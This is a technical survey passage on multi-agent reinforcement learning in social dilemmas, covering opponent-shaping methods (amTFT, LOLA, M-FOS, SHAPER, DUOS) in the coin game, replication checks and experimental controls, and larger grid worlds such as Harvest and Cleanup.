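Suppose the partner takes a coin of the amTFT agent's colour. In the simulations, the partner goes on to earn 4 points on average, compared with 3 if it had walked past, so it gains 1 point. With α = 2, the punishment must lower the partner's score by more than 2 points. If each player earns 0.05 points per step when both are restrained and nothing when both are greedy, the agent has to play greedily for just over 40 steps.

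Ordinary tit-for-tat resumes cooperation only after the partner has cooperated, whereas amTFT resumes when its punishment count runs out, whatever the partner did in the meantime. This reliably lets a partner that made a mistake return to cooperation, but it also gives a persistent cheat another chance to cheat after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α each time to limit this.

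They also proved that, under certain conditions, even a partner that knows exactly how amTFT works does best by cooperating whenever amTFT does. Roughly, the most the partner could gain from one deviation has to be less than what it would lose if cooperation broke down. The proof assumes exact values for every move, which a trained network can only approximate.

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with the two fixed policies and with Grim, which plays greedily for the rest of the game once its partner makes a move that Grim's restrained policy would not have made. The table shows the three measures from the 2017 tournament: self-match (the score with a copy of itself), safety against a greedy partner, and a partner's incentive to show restraint.

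| Agent | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restrained | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always greedy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

amTFT is the only one of the four that makes restraint pay for its partner. It loses some points to greedy partners, mostly because it has to be robbed before it reacts.

Grim performs almost exactly like an agent that is always greedy, even when it plays with a copy of itself, because it judges its partner by actions. If a coin lies one square up and one square to the right, a restrained agent can reach it by going up first or right first. If Grim's own policy goes up, it treats a partner that goes right as a defector. amTFT instead measures how much the partner gained from its move. The two routes are worth the same, so the tally doesn't change. Judging by value also gives some protection against errors in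 the learned policies, because a slightly odd move usually gains the partner very little.

amTFT needs a simulator of the game, and it may have to run many simulations after a single move, which takes a lot of computation. Lerer and Peysakhovich replaced the simulations with a neural network that estimates each move's value, but this version didn't maintain cooperation as well. The network had to be accurate even about moves that cooperating players never make, such as taking the partner's coin, so it needed extra training with greedy and random play.

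amTFT can also teach. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against a fixed partner, it learned to exploit a restrained partner and learned greed, more slowly, from a greedy one. Against amTFT it learned to cooperate, and both players ended up with more points than two greedy agents would get. A naive learner can therefore learn restraint if its partner already reciprocates, which two beginners never do for each other.

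### Judging a partner by results

amTFT has to see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, dropped this requirement. Their agent looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly when the average is below it:

threshold = (1 − α) × (reward when both cooperate) + α × (reward when only the agent cooperates)

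The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. With the 2017 coin-game scores and α = 0.05, the threshold for a whole game would be 0.95 × 68 + 0.05 × (−56) = 61.8 points. In practice, the agent simulates games in advance to find a threshold for each moment and makes some allowance for bad luck.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the method on two games other than Coins. In a fishing game, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. An agent gets 1 point for catching a young fish, but if it leaves the fish alone, the fish swims across, matures, and is worth 3 points to the partner. In a version of Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Agents using the method kept cooperating with cooperative partners and soon stopped greedy ones from fully exploiting them.

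When luck strongly affects rewards, an agent that relies on them is slow to detect a selfish partner. In a riskier version of Pong, when one player scored, the other usually lost nothing but occasionally lost a large amount, with the same average loss as before. In short games, a selfish partner could exploit the outcome-based agent before enough losses had built up. amTFT avoided this problem because it calculates what a move is worth on average. The coin game would pose a milder form of the problem, since an agent may earn little because few coins of its colour have appeared.

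### LOLA and the look-ahead term

amTFT responds to what a partner does in the current game. Opponent shaping aims at what the partner will learn from it. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2017.

Let θ be the weights of the agent's network and φ those of its partner's, and let R₁ and R₂ be their expected returns. A naive learner takes a small step in the direction that raises its own return, treating φ as fixed:

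θ ← θ + α∇θR₁(θ, φ)

The symbol ∇θ stands for the direction in which a change to θ raises the return fastest, and α is now the step size. LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take such a step itself, and calculates its own return after that step:

θ ← θ + α∇θR₁(θ, φ + Δφ), where Δφ = β∇φR₂(θ, φ)

For small steps, the return inside this formula is approximately

R₁(θ, φ) + Δφ · ∇φR₁(θ, φ)

A naive learner uses only the first part. The second part, the look-ahead term, is positive when the partner's next learning step will help the agent and negative when it will hurt the agent. The partner's step Δφ depends on θ, so the agent can influence it through its own behaviour.

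If a LOLA agent in the coin game becomes slightly more likely to take its partner's coins after losing one of its own, the partner gets slightly less reward from taking the agent's coins. The partner's next update then makes it less likely to take them, so the agent loses fewer coins. The look-ahead term rewards the agent for this change, an incentive that a naive learner lacks. In the original experiments, when two LOLA agents played together, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour, though later researchers had trouble reproducing LOLA's success in this game.

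Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) list several weaknesses of LOLA in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. LOLA looks only a step or so ahead, and its basic form requires access to the partner's weights and rewards. It also has to estimate how one gradient changes another, and these estimates are noisy. It treats its partner as a naive learner, which is wrong when the partner also uses LOLA.

LOLA agents can score badly against each other because each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. Lu and colleagues tested LOLA in a game of chicken, where two drivers who both go straight lose 100 points each. Going straight is a good way to teach a naive learner to swerve, but when two LOLA agents each tried it on the other, they averaged −85.96.

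### M-FOS treats a partner's learning as a game

Lu and colleagues proposed Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which does not use LOLA's formula. It treats the partner's learning process as a larger game in which each move is a complete episode of the original game. After every episode, the partner updates its policy as usual, and M-FOS uses the result to choose how to play the next episode. M-FOS is trained to maximise its total reward over all the episodes, so it can accept a loss early on if this leads the partner to learn behaviour that raises M-FOS's reward later.

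M-FOS doesn't require a model of how the partner learns, because it learns by trial and error from the effects of the partner's learning. In the coin game, one network takes the previous episode as input and passes a short list of numbers to a second network, which chooses the moves. Training used sequences of 16 episodes of 16 steps each. The partner was a naive learner using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that keeps each update small.

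| Pair | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and PPO learner | 44.26 | −24.62 | 19.64 |
| Two M-FOS agents | 20.56 | 20.56 | 41.12 |
| Two PPO learners | 4.25 | 4.25 | 8.50 |

M-FOS earned the highest score in the table, 44.26, by exploiting the PPO learner. It taught the learner to cooperate, so that over the 16 episodes the learner became more likely to pick up coins of its own colour, but M-FOS went on taking the learner's coins. Together, the two earned less than half as much as a pair of M-FOS agents.

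This is easier to see in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until its naive partner had become cooperative. It then alternated between defection and a kind of extortion, in which the partner does better by cooperating but M-FOS takes most of the benefit. The partner kept learning to cooperate as M-FOS changed its policy, and ended up with −2.14 points per round, slightly worse than the −2 it would have got if both players had always defected.

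M-FOS agents cooperate with each other only after special training, in which Lu and colleagues first paired each agent with naive learners and gradually replaced these with another M-FOS agent. Without this schedule, the result would have depended heavily on how the two agents were initialized. Even with the schedule, cooperation in the coin game was far from complete. The score of 20.56 is the total reward over 240 steps, or about one point every 12 steps, on a three-by-three board where a coin is never more than four steps away.

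### SHAPER keeps one memory across episodes

In 2024, Khan and colleagues simplified M-FOS. Their method, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network both to track the partner's learning and to choose moves. An ordinary recurrent agent clears its memory after each episode, but SHAPER keeps its memory across episodes until it is paired with a new partner. It can therefore react to a coin its partner just took and also detect that the partner has become more restrained since the first episode.

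Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the network's weights and move towards those that score best. They found this worked better than gradient-based reinforcement learning over such long stretches of play. The table gives average scores per episode in the coin game. The Good Shepherd is an earlier shaping method whose agent had no memory in these tests.

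| Agent | Its score | Naive learner's score | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 1.27 |
| SHAPER | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 0.94 | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| Another naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

SHAPER's own score was higher than that of either version of M-FOS, but the M-FOS agent trained with evolution strategies had by far the highest combined score with its partner. It was also the only shaping agent whose partner finished with a positive score. None of these pairs came close to the roughly 20 points that two fully cooperative agents would earn together on this board.

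SHAPER's behaviour fits this reading. Early in a series, it encouraged its partner to collect coins of the partner's own colour, and then it took advantage of the habit. When both agents had last taken coins of the partner's colour, SHAPER next took one of its own colour about 25% of the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that these occasional concessions kept the partner collecting its own colour.

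SHAPER can exploit its partner in one game and benefit both players in another. In a larger grid game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, SHAPER scored 22.44 and its naive partner scored 21.49, while two naive learners scored 5.56 each.

### Estimating what a partner's moves are worth to it

LOLA needs a model of how its partner's weights will change, and during training M-FOS and SHAPER need to play through many rounds of a partner's learning. Lee and colleagues describe a third group of methods, which shape a partner using estimates of the return it can expect from its actions. The main examples are LOQA, by Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), and Advantage Alignment, by Duque and colleagues soon after.

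LOQA stands for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness. A Q-value is the total reward a player can expect after taking a particular action. LOQA assumes that its partner favours actions with higher Q-values, according to

probability of action b = exp(Q(b)) ÷ Σ exp(Q(b′))

where the sum covers all the partner's possible actions. The agent's own behaviour affects these Q-values, because it affects what the partner earns later. By changing its policy, the agent can therefore change what it expects the partner to do.

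Suppose the partner can take the agent's coin, with a Q-value of 1.5, or leave it, with a Q-value of 1.0. The formula gives the partner a 38% chance of leaving the coin. If the agent learns to retaliate and this lowers the value of taking the coin to 0.5, the chance rises to 62%. LOQA searches for policy changes like this one without having to calculate how the partner's network will update.

Advantage Alignment uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the player's average action in the same situation. Its update combines the agent's own past advantages with the partner's current one. This makes actions that help the partner more likely if play has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the partner more likely if it has gone badly. The agent thus learns a form of reciprocity without the designer having to program it explicitly.

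Researchers tested agents from both methods against partners that always cooperate and partners that always defect. Both tests are necessary. In the 2017 tournament, amTFT and the always-restrained agent could be told apart only when paired with a greedy partner. An always-greedy agent also does well against a greedy partner, but its high score against a restrained partner shows that it does not cooperate. A reciprocating agent should score about as much as a restrained one against a partner that always cooperates, and lose little against a partner that always defects.

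However, these partners never learn, so the tests can show whether an agent reciprocates but not whether it shapes its partner's learning. It is also unclear how robust the two methods are, because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the methods' published results in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and left both out of the tournament described below.

### How mutual exploitation can lead to cooperation

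M-FOS agents learn to exploit naive partners but partly cooperate with each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) traced one way that agents that learn to exploit others can come to cooperate. They used only the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, over 100 rounds, not the coin game.

Their agents are sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game before choosing a move. Such a network can adapt to its partner within a single game, while its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning. Weis and colleagues broke the process into three steps:

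1. They trained an agent against a wide range of simple partners with fixed, randomly chosen habits. It learned to work out what kind of partner it had and to adopt the best response during the game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, because an agent that adapts to its partner can be pushed into cooperating on bad terms.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative during the game, and training then reinforced the change until both cooperated.

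The three steps also work together in one training run. Agents learned to cooperate when they played half their games with another learner and half with the simple partners. They ended up defecting if they played only each other, or if the researchers told them at the start who their partner was. Cooperation depended on having to infer what the partner was like. Agents in the goal-inference games also have to make inferences, but about a secret colour instead of a strategy.

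The training needed no separate mechanism for shaping, and two different learning methods gave the same result. But it is not yet known whether the same training would work in the coin game, where an agent would have to judge from a series of steps whether its partner has cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player sees this immediately.

### The 2026 tournament

In 2026, Lee and colleagues published a tournament that included the coin game and a new method, Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS). DUOS uses a second network to find the agent's learning rule, which researchers normally design by hand. This network takes the agent's recent experience as input and determines how to change the agent's policy. It is trained to maximise the agent's reward over the whole learning process. During play, it does not need access to the partner's policy, rewards or learning method.

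In the coin game, the second network controls only the size and direction of each learning step. It assigns a multiplier between −1 and 1 to each of nine situations, defined by which kind of coin each player last collected. A multiplier of 1 leaves an ordinary policy gradient step unchanged, 0 cancels it, and a negative number reverses it. DUOS could in principle learn more from some situations than from others and so respond to its partner's behavior.

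Each pair of agents played 16 episodes. The fifth entrant, Reciprocator, gives an agent extra reward for returning its partner's favours and injuries. Scores are points per rewarded step:

| Method | Average score | Score against the naive learner | Naive learner's score | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 0.334 | 0.534 | −0.754 | −0.220 |
| M-FOS | 0.194 | 0.411 | −0.447 | −0.036 |
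| DUOS | 0.048 | 0.230 | −0.216 | 0.014 |
| Naive learner (PPO) | −0.289 | – | – | – |
| Reciprocator | −0.559 | −0.272 | 0.259 | −0.013 |

SHAPER won by taking other agents' coins. Its joint score with the naive learner is negative, so the two would have scored more in total if neither had moved. In the full results, nine of the ten pairings of different methods have a joint score below zero. The exception is DUOS with the naive learner, at 0.014. The joint score is positive only when more than half of the coins go to the right player, so there was practically no cooperation between different methods in the tournament.

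DUOS's third place doesn't reflect shaping either. All nine of its multipliers ended up between 0.99 and 1.00, which makes it an ordinary learner. Lee and colleagues think the form of the rule caused this, because a multiplier can only rescale an ordinary step. Part of DUOS's average also came from beating Reciprocator, which needs more than 16 episodes to have an effect. Without Reciprocator, the other four keep the same order, but DUOS's average falls to −0.087.

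The method did better in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it had more freedom because its rule can change the probability of each action directly. By the end, a naive partner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the partner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. This is good evidence of shaping, because it shows that the partner had responded to how DUOS's policy changed over time. DUOS cooperated almost all the time with a copy of itself, and it had the best average over all five games in the tournament.

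Lee and colleagues also trained versions of DUOS and M-FOS specifically to play the coin game with agents of the same type. M-FOS scored about the same from the first episode to the last. DUOS began each series near zero and overtook M-FOS after the tenth episode. Their scores over the whole series were similar, at 0.075 points per step for DUOS and 0.073 for M-FOS. Two restrained agents that took the shortest route to every coin would each earn about 0.7 points per step.

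## Shortcuts and failed replications in the coin game

In Khan and colleagues' coin-game experiments, the memoryless Good Shepherd scored 5.44 points per episode against naive learners, while SHAPER, which keeps its memory across episodes, scored 4.63. The medians over 100 runs were 4.48 for Good Shepherd and 3.46 for SHAPER. Good Shepherd's lead is unexpected because an agent without memory doesn't know what its partner did, so it shouldn't be able to retaliate. When the partners went on learning for 5,000 episodes, the two methods scored about the same, 5.38 and 5.21.

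Memory did matter in repeated matching pennies, where one player wins when both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins when they choose different sides. SHAPER won 0.9 points per round from a naive learner, and the Good Shepherd won nothing. Khan and colleagues therefore suspected that something about the coin game made memory unnecessary.

### What the board shows about past moves

Their explanation is that on their nine-square board with two coins, a collected coin reappears at once on a random square, possibly one where a player is standing.

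Suppose the red player is in the middle of the left column, the blue player is in the middle of the right column, and the red coin is in the centre. Both players step into the centre and both collect the coin. One time in nine, the coin reappears in the centre, so both players and the red coin are on the same square.

When both players and a red coin are on the centre square, the coin must have just reappeared, because a player collects any coin on the square it enters or stays on. Whoever took the previous coin is still standing where it was, so both players must have taken it there. A replacement coin keeps the old one's colour, so the blue player has just taken a red coin. A red agent without memory can learn to go for blue coins whenever it sees this arrangement, which amounts to retaliation.

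A coin under only one player is ambiguous. If the red player is standing on a blue coin, red may have just taken that coin, or the blue player may have taken a coin on another square and the replacement may have appeared under red.

The arrangement can also arise by chance at the start of an episode. Khan and colleagues put the probability at 0.12%, which doesn't fit a nine-square board. If each position is random, the probability that both players and one particular coin share a square is 1 in 81, or 1.23%. For both players and both coins, it is 1 in 729, or 0.14%. Khan and colleagues refer to all objects starting on the same square, which suggests the second case, but their figure looks like 1.23% with the decimal point one place off.

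A red agent needs to recognise only the red coin, so the relevant chance is 1 in 81. Suppose the players reach a red coin together once per episode. The clue then follows a real grab in about 1 episode in 9 and a chance start in 1 in 81, so it is right about 90% of the time. With the paper's figure, it would be right about 99% of the time, so it is good evidence in both cases.

It is less certain that this clue explains the Good Shepherd's score, because the clue appears after only a ninth of shared grabs and disappears once the players move. Khan and colleagues did not report a test in which coins never reappeared under players. A fixed policy might also exploit a learner without retaliating. Whatever the cause, an agent without memory did as well as one with it, so a high score in this version doesn't show that an agent remembers and responds to its partner's actions.

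This seems to contradict Lerer and Peysakhovich, who wrote in 2017 that agents cannot maintain cooperation in Coins without memory because the current state holds no information about a partner's past behaviour. The two papers used different rules:

| Version | What the board shows about the last grab |
|---|---|
| Five-by-five board, at most one coin (2017) | Almost nothing |
| Three-by-three board, one coin, replaced at once in a random colour | If coins can reappear under players, both players on a coin means that one has just taken the other's coin, but not which one |
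| Three-by-three board, two coins, each replaced at once in its own colour | Both players on a coin shows who took the other's coin |

In the 2017 version, an empty board stays empty for about ten steps on average, and the next coin has a random colour and position. Nothing records the colour of the last coin or who took it. But a player's position can still hint at what the player is about to do, for example when the red player is one step from a blue coin. The word "impossible" in the 2017 claim is therefore slightly too strong for this version, and the claim is false for the two-coin version.

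### When a beginner never gets a coin

A shaping agent trains with many beginners and comes to know the small board very well. Khan and colleagues found that it could then stop its partner from learning by reaching every coin first. The partner collects nothing, and its only reward signal is the 2-point loss each time the shaping agent takes one of its coins. It incurs these losses whatever it does, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

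Lerer and Peysakhovich had already noticed a milder form of this. They thought beginners learned slowly beside a greedy partner because that partner grabbed coins so quickly.

The scores alone don't distinguish such suppression from shaping. In the Good Shepherd's games, its partner scored −4.17. These two accounts of an average episode both produce that score, along with the Good Shepherd's 5.44:

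| | Good Shepherd's own coins | Partner's coins taken by the Good Shepherd | Partner's own coins collected by the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner learns nothing | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Partner learns restraint | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

In the first case, the Good Shepherd has kept a beginner from learning. In the second, it exploits a partner that collects only its own coins.

Khan and colleagues made learning easier by changing what each player observes. In the player-centred view, the player is always in the middle of the picture. The board's edges wrap around, so it looks the same from every square and the change hides nothing useful. A beginner has less to learn because a coin can be in only nine positions relative to the player, whereas the ordinary view has 81 combinations of the player's square and the coin's. Once a beginner learns to step left towards a coin, it can do so anywhere on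 the board.

They also proposed a test to run before any shaping experiment. The researcher trains a beginner against partners that already play well, then compares its coin count with that of a beginner trained beside a partner that never moved. With the player-centred view, beginners learned to collect roughly as many coins as their skilled opponents, which were a pretrained learner and two kinds of greedy player.

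In a separate control, Khan and colleagues tested whether SHAPER did well only because of its head start. They replaced it with an ordinary learner that had finished training. This learner knew the game well but had no training in shaping. It scored 0.70 points per episode and its partner scored −0.30, so experience alone doesn't explain SHAPER's score of 4.63.

### Repeating the coin-game results

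Before running their 2026 tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the methods they planned to include. Their own method, DUOS, was also competing, which could have biased these checks, but they wrote down nearly all the rules for passing in advance. They also kept SHAPER and M-FOS in the coin-game tournament despite doubts about both, and both finished ahead of DUOS.

These were the checks in the coin game itself:

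| Method | Pass rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS with a naive learner | M-FOS scores at least 33.2 and the learner at most −18.5, in two of three runs | 70.89 and −75.00; two of three runs met the rule | Passed, stronger than published |
| Two M-FOS agents | At least 15.4, in two of three runs | 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42 | Failed |
| Reciprocator with a naive learner | The learner's own-colour rate rises, and stays at 52% or less in control runs | 61.7%, with control runs at 47.3% and 53.1% | Uninformative |
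| SHAPER | None | All three training runs finished | No comparison with a published score |

The thresholds for M-FOS are three quarters of the scores that Lu and colleagues published in 2022. M-FOS easily passed the threshold when playing with a naive learner, but the two players' new scores add up to −4.11, so slightly more coins went to the wrong player than to the right one. The published scores of 44.26 and −24.62 add up to 19.64, which means that more coins went to the right player in the original result.

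If an agent picked up 71 coins regardless of colour while its partner collected none, it would score about 71 and its partner about −71. Lee and colleagues found scores close to these. Their M-FOS agent may have been better at shaping or better at keeping coins away from a beginner, and a pass rule based on the two scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Lu and colleagues measured a rise in the learner's own-colour rate, which is better evidence of shaping.

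Cooperation between two M-FOS agents was harder to reproduce. One of the three runs beat the published 20.56, and the other two fell short of the lower threshold of 15.4, one of them narrowly. Lee and colleagues then trained M-FOS the same way on the tournament version of the game, without a pass rule, and got 29.95, 25.98 and −3.48. M-FOS's near tie with DUOS is based on the average of these three runs. The agents cooperated to some extent in two of them and not at all in the third.

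Reciprocator's result shows why control runs are useful. In the four runs with Reciprocator, a naive learner took its own colour 61.7% of the time, and all four met the criterion set for them. But in one of the two control runs without Reciprocator, the rate reached 53.1%, above the 52% limit. The rate was still higher with Reciprocator, but two control runs are too few to show how much it varies without it.

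SHAPER won the coin-game tournament, but its performance was not checked against its published coin-game score. A direct comparison would have been difficult because the tournament used a different naive learner and much shorter series.

Lu and colleagues left LOLA out of their coin-game comparison. They cited earlier work in which a later version of LOLA and a related method, Meta-MAPG, achieved no significant results even in a simplified coin game with a fully cooperative reward. Their coin-game table therefore covers only M-FOS and ordinary PPO learners.

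### Checks in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lee and colleagues ran separate checks in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is quicker to run and has more published results to compare with.

| Method | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Published scores of −0.51 for M-FOS and −2.14 for the naive learner | About −0.48 and −2.17 in both runs: passed |
| SHAPER | At least 3.15 points per round | 2.97 on average, with one of three runs passing: failed narrowly |
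| Reciprocator | Shaping in at least five of eight runs | None of eight with the paper's formula, all eight with the released code: passed with the code |
| LOQA | The published policy in at least two of three runs | One of three with the paper's settings, none of three with the released code's settings: failed |
| Advantage Alignment | The published policy | None of six runs: failed |

SHAPER's failure means little, because Lee and colleagues had to set their own threshold for success. The SHAPER paper reports results only for much longer games than the ones they ran.

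The failure to reproduce LOQA is more serious, because neither set of settings worked reliably. But three runs per set are few, and a reproduction can fail because the paper omits a detail or because the method is weak.

Advantage Alignment had no released code for its Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. A version adapted from the authors' code for other games didn't reproduce the result, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code. The paper doesn't give the payoffs, so they had to guess them and tried two sets. LOQA's own results hadn't reproduced with that code, and the rebuilt Advantage Alignment may have failed for the same reason. Lee and colleagues don't report testing either method in the coin game, so these failures aren't direct evidence about the coin-game results.

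### Errors in code and settings

The clearest documented bug in early coin-game code is LOLA's tie rule, which gave the red agent every tied coin. If the tied coin is red, the red agent gains 1 point and the blue agent gets nothing. If it is blue, the red agent gains 1 point and the blue agent loses 2. When both colours are equally common, the red agent therefore gains an average of 1 point per tie and the blue agent loses an average of 1, whereas under a fair rule both would average zero.

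The bug also makes retaliation one-sided. The red agent can punish its partner by racing it for a blue coin, but the blue agent gets nothing from a red coin unless it arrives first. In reciprocity experiments that use this code, the two agents therefore have different incentives, even though the game is supposed to be symmetric.

Papers and their code can also differ without an obvious bug. Reciprocator worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma only with its released code. The SHAPER paper lists a learning rate of 0.01 for the coin game, but the authors' configuration file has 0.1. Lee and colleagues used 0.1.

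### Controls for a coin-game study

These problems suggest several controls, most of them cheap on such a small board:

- **An agent without memory.** If it does as well as the full method, the score isn't evidence that memory matters. Researchers could also stop coins from reappearing under players, but two players on one square would still suggest that they had just raced for a coin. The memoryless agent is therefore needed even with the new rule.
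- **Beginners against skilled partners.** Each beginner should be able to learn to collect coins before anyone interprets a low score as a response to shaping. If it can't, the player-centred view may help.
- **Coin counts for both players.** A study should report how many coins of each colour each player took in every episode. The counts determine the scores, but the scores don't determine the counts.
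- **Fixed partners.** One should always be restrained and another always greedy, to separate reciprocity from plain restraint or greed.
- **A replay with a frozen policy.** The shaping agent uses its final policy from the first episode, against a new learner. If the learner changes just as much, the gradual steering wasn't needed. Lee and colleagues used this control in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the coin game.
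- **Pairs of ordinary learners.** There should be enough of these runs to show how far the own-colour rate drifts without any shaping.
- **Swapped colours.** Each agent should play both red and blue, which would expose a tie rule that favours one side.
- **Separate results for every training run.** An average can hide a run in which cooperation failed, as it did for M-FOS. The exact code and configuration files should accompany the results, along with the rules for ties and new coins.

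## Larger grid worlds with mixed motives

On the nine-square coin board, a skilled agent can reach every coin before a beginner does, and the position of a coin can reveal a partner's last move. Researchers have also built larger worlds, where more than two agents can play, each agent sees only part of the map, and food can run out permanently.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two of the earliest of these environments. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Firing earns no points, but a player that removes its rival has the apples to itself until the rival returns.

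In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of it gets a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The trained wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. They either met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

Here too, no single action counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues measured behaviour after training. They counted how often an agent fired while both players were in the game in Gathering, and how many wolves were present at each capture in Wolfpack. Gathering agents fired more when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed a rival for longer. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

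The researchers then sorted the trained agents into cooperators and defectors. In Gathering, the cooperators had trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defectors had trained with scarce apples and long removals. Games between agents drawn from these groups gave the four payoffs in a two-by-two table. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Depending on its settings, Wolfpack could be a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of chicken or a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates but risky otherwise.

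One weakness of this method is that the two groups may also differ in skill. An agent that trained among plentiful apples may be bad at finding scarce ones, which would lower its score whether or not it was peaceful.

The payoff table also leaves out how hard each behaviour is to learn. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to hitting a moving rival being harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together being harder to learn than hunting alone. By this reasoning, the dilemma coin game resembles Wolfpack, because a restrained agent has to take account of a coin's colour, which a greedy agent can ignore.

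### Harvest and Cleanup

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied two five-player games in which selfish behaviour earns an immediate reward but does harm later. Apples are again worth 1 point. A player can fine another, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 point from the player imposing the fine.

In Harvest, an apple grows back faster when more apples remain nearby:

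| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0% | Never |

The waits assume that nobody picks the remaining apples in the meantime. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a player on its own should almost never take the last apple in a patch. With four other players, an apple that one player leaves may be taken by another.

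In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste builds up in the water, and players have to leave the field to remove it. Each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow, so nobody can score until someone cleans.

Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram because a two-by-two table can't describe a game with five players. The diagram shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of other players who cooperate. As an invented example, suppose that in a three-player version of Cleanup, 10 apples grow if one player cleans, 12 if two do and 15 if all three do. A player that never cleans has time to pick twice as many apples as one that does.

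| Other players who clean | Payoff for cleaning | Payoff for not cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |

A player should clean if nobody else will, but once one player is cleaning, the other two do better by staying in the field. The group therefore settles on one cleaner, who gets 2 apples while the others get 4 each. If all three cleaned, each would get 5, which is more than the free riders get.

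In the real games, researchers must measure these payoffs. Hughes and colleagues produced free riders in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. The resulting diagrams confirmed that both games are social dilemmas. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that even exploited cooperators in these two games earn more than they would if everyone defected, as in the example. The dilemma coin game is harsher, since agents that held back with a greedy partner in the 2017 tournament earned far less than each agent did when both were greedy.

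A group's total score says nothing about who got what, so Hughes and colleagues also measured equality:

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of players) ÷ (2 × number of players × total return)

If three players earn 2, 4 and 4, the differences add up to 8, and equality is 1 − 8/60 = 0.87. Their sustainability measure is the average step at which rewards arrive. A group that strips a Harvest map by step 100 would score below 100, while one that picks steadily throughout the episode would score about 500.

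Ordinary learners did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then changed what some agents were trained to maximise, by subtracting a penalty for unequal rewards:

adjusted reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

The comparison uses a running total of each player's rewards, in which older rewards count for less. The two penalties worked in different games. Agents that disliked being ahead solved Cleanup, with two of the five regularly cleaning large amounts of waste, but nearly the whole group had to share this dislike because such agents are easy to exploit. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind was enough, because it fined players that took too much, though the fines used up a large part of what the group gained. Both benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty, which suggests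 that the penalty helps because it comes at the moment of the selfish act, long before the apples run out.

### How much of its reward an agent can keep

Some dilemmas are easier to resolve than others. In 2025, Willis, Du and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, proposed a way to measure this. Every agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other players:

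reward after sharing = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. A low level means a strong dilemma. With n players it can't fall below 1/n, because at s = 1/n everyone receives an equal share of the total reward.

In the three-player example, suppose one other player cleans. If the third player cleans too, it earns 3 and the others earn 3 and 6, so its weighted reward is 3s + 4.5(1 − s). If it doesn't, it earns 4 and the others earn 2 and 4, so its weighted reward is 4s + 3(1 − s). Cleaning is better when s is below 0.6. When both others clean, the limit is 0.67, and when neither does, cleaning is always better. The self-interest level is the lowest of these limits, 0.6.

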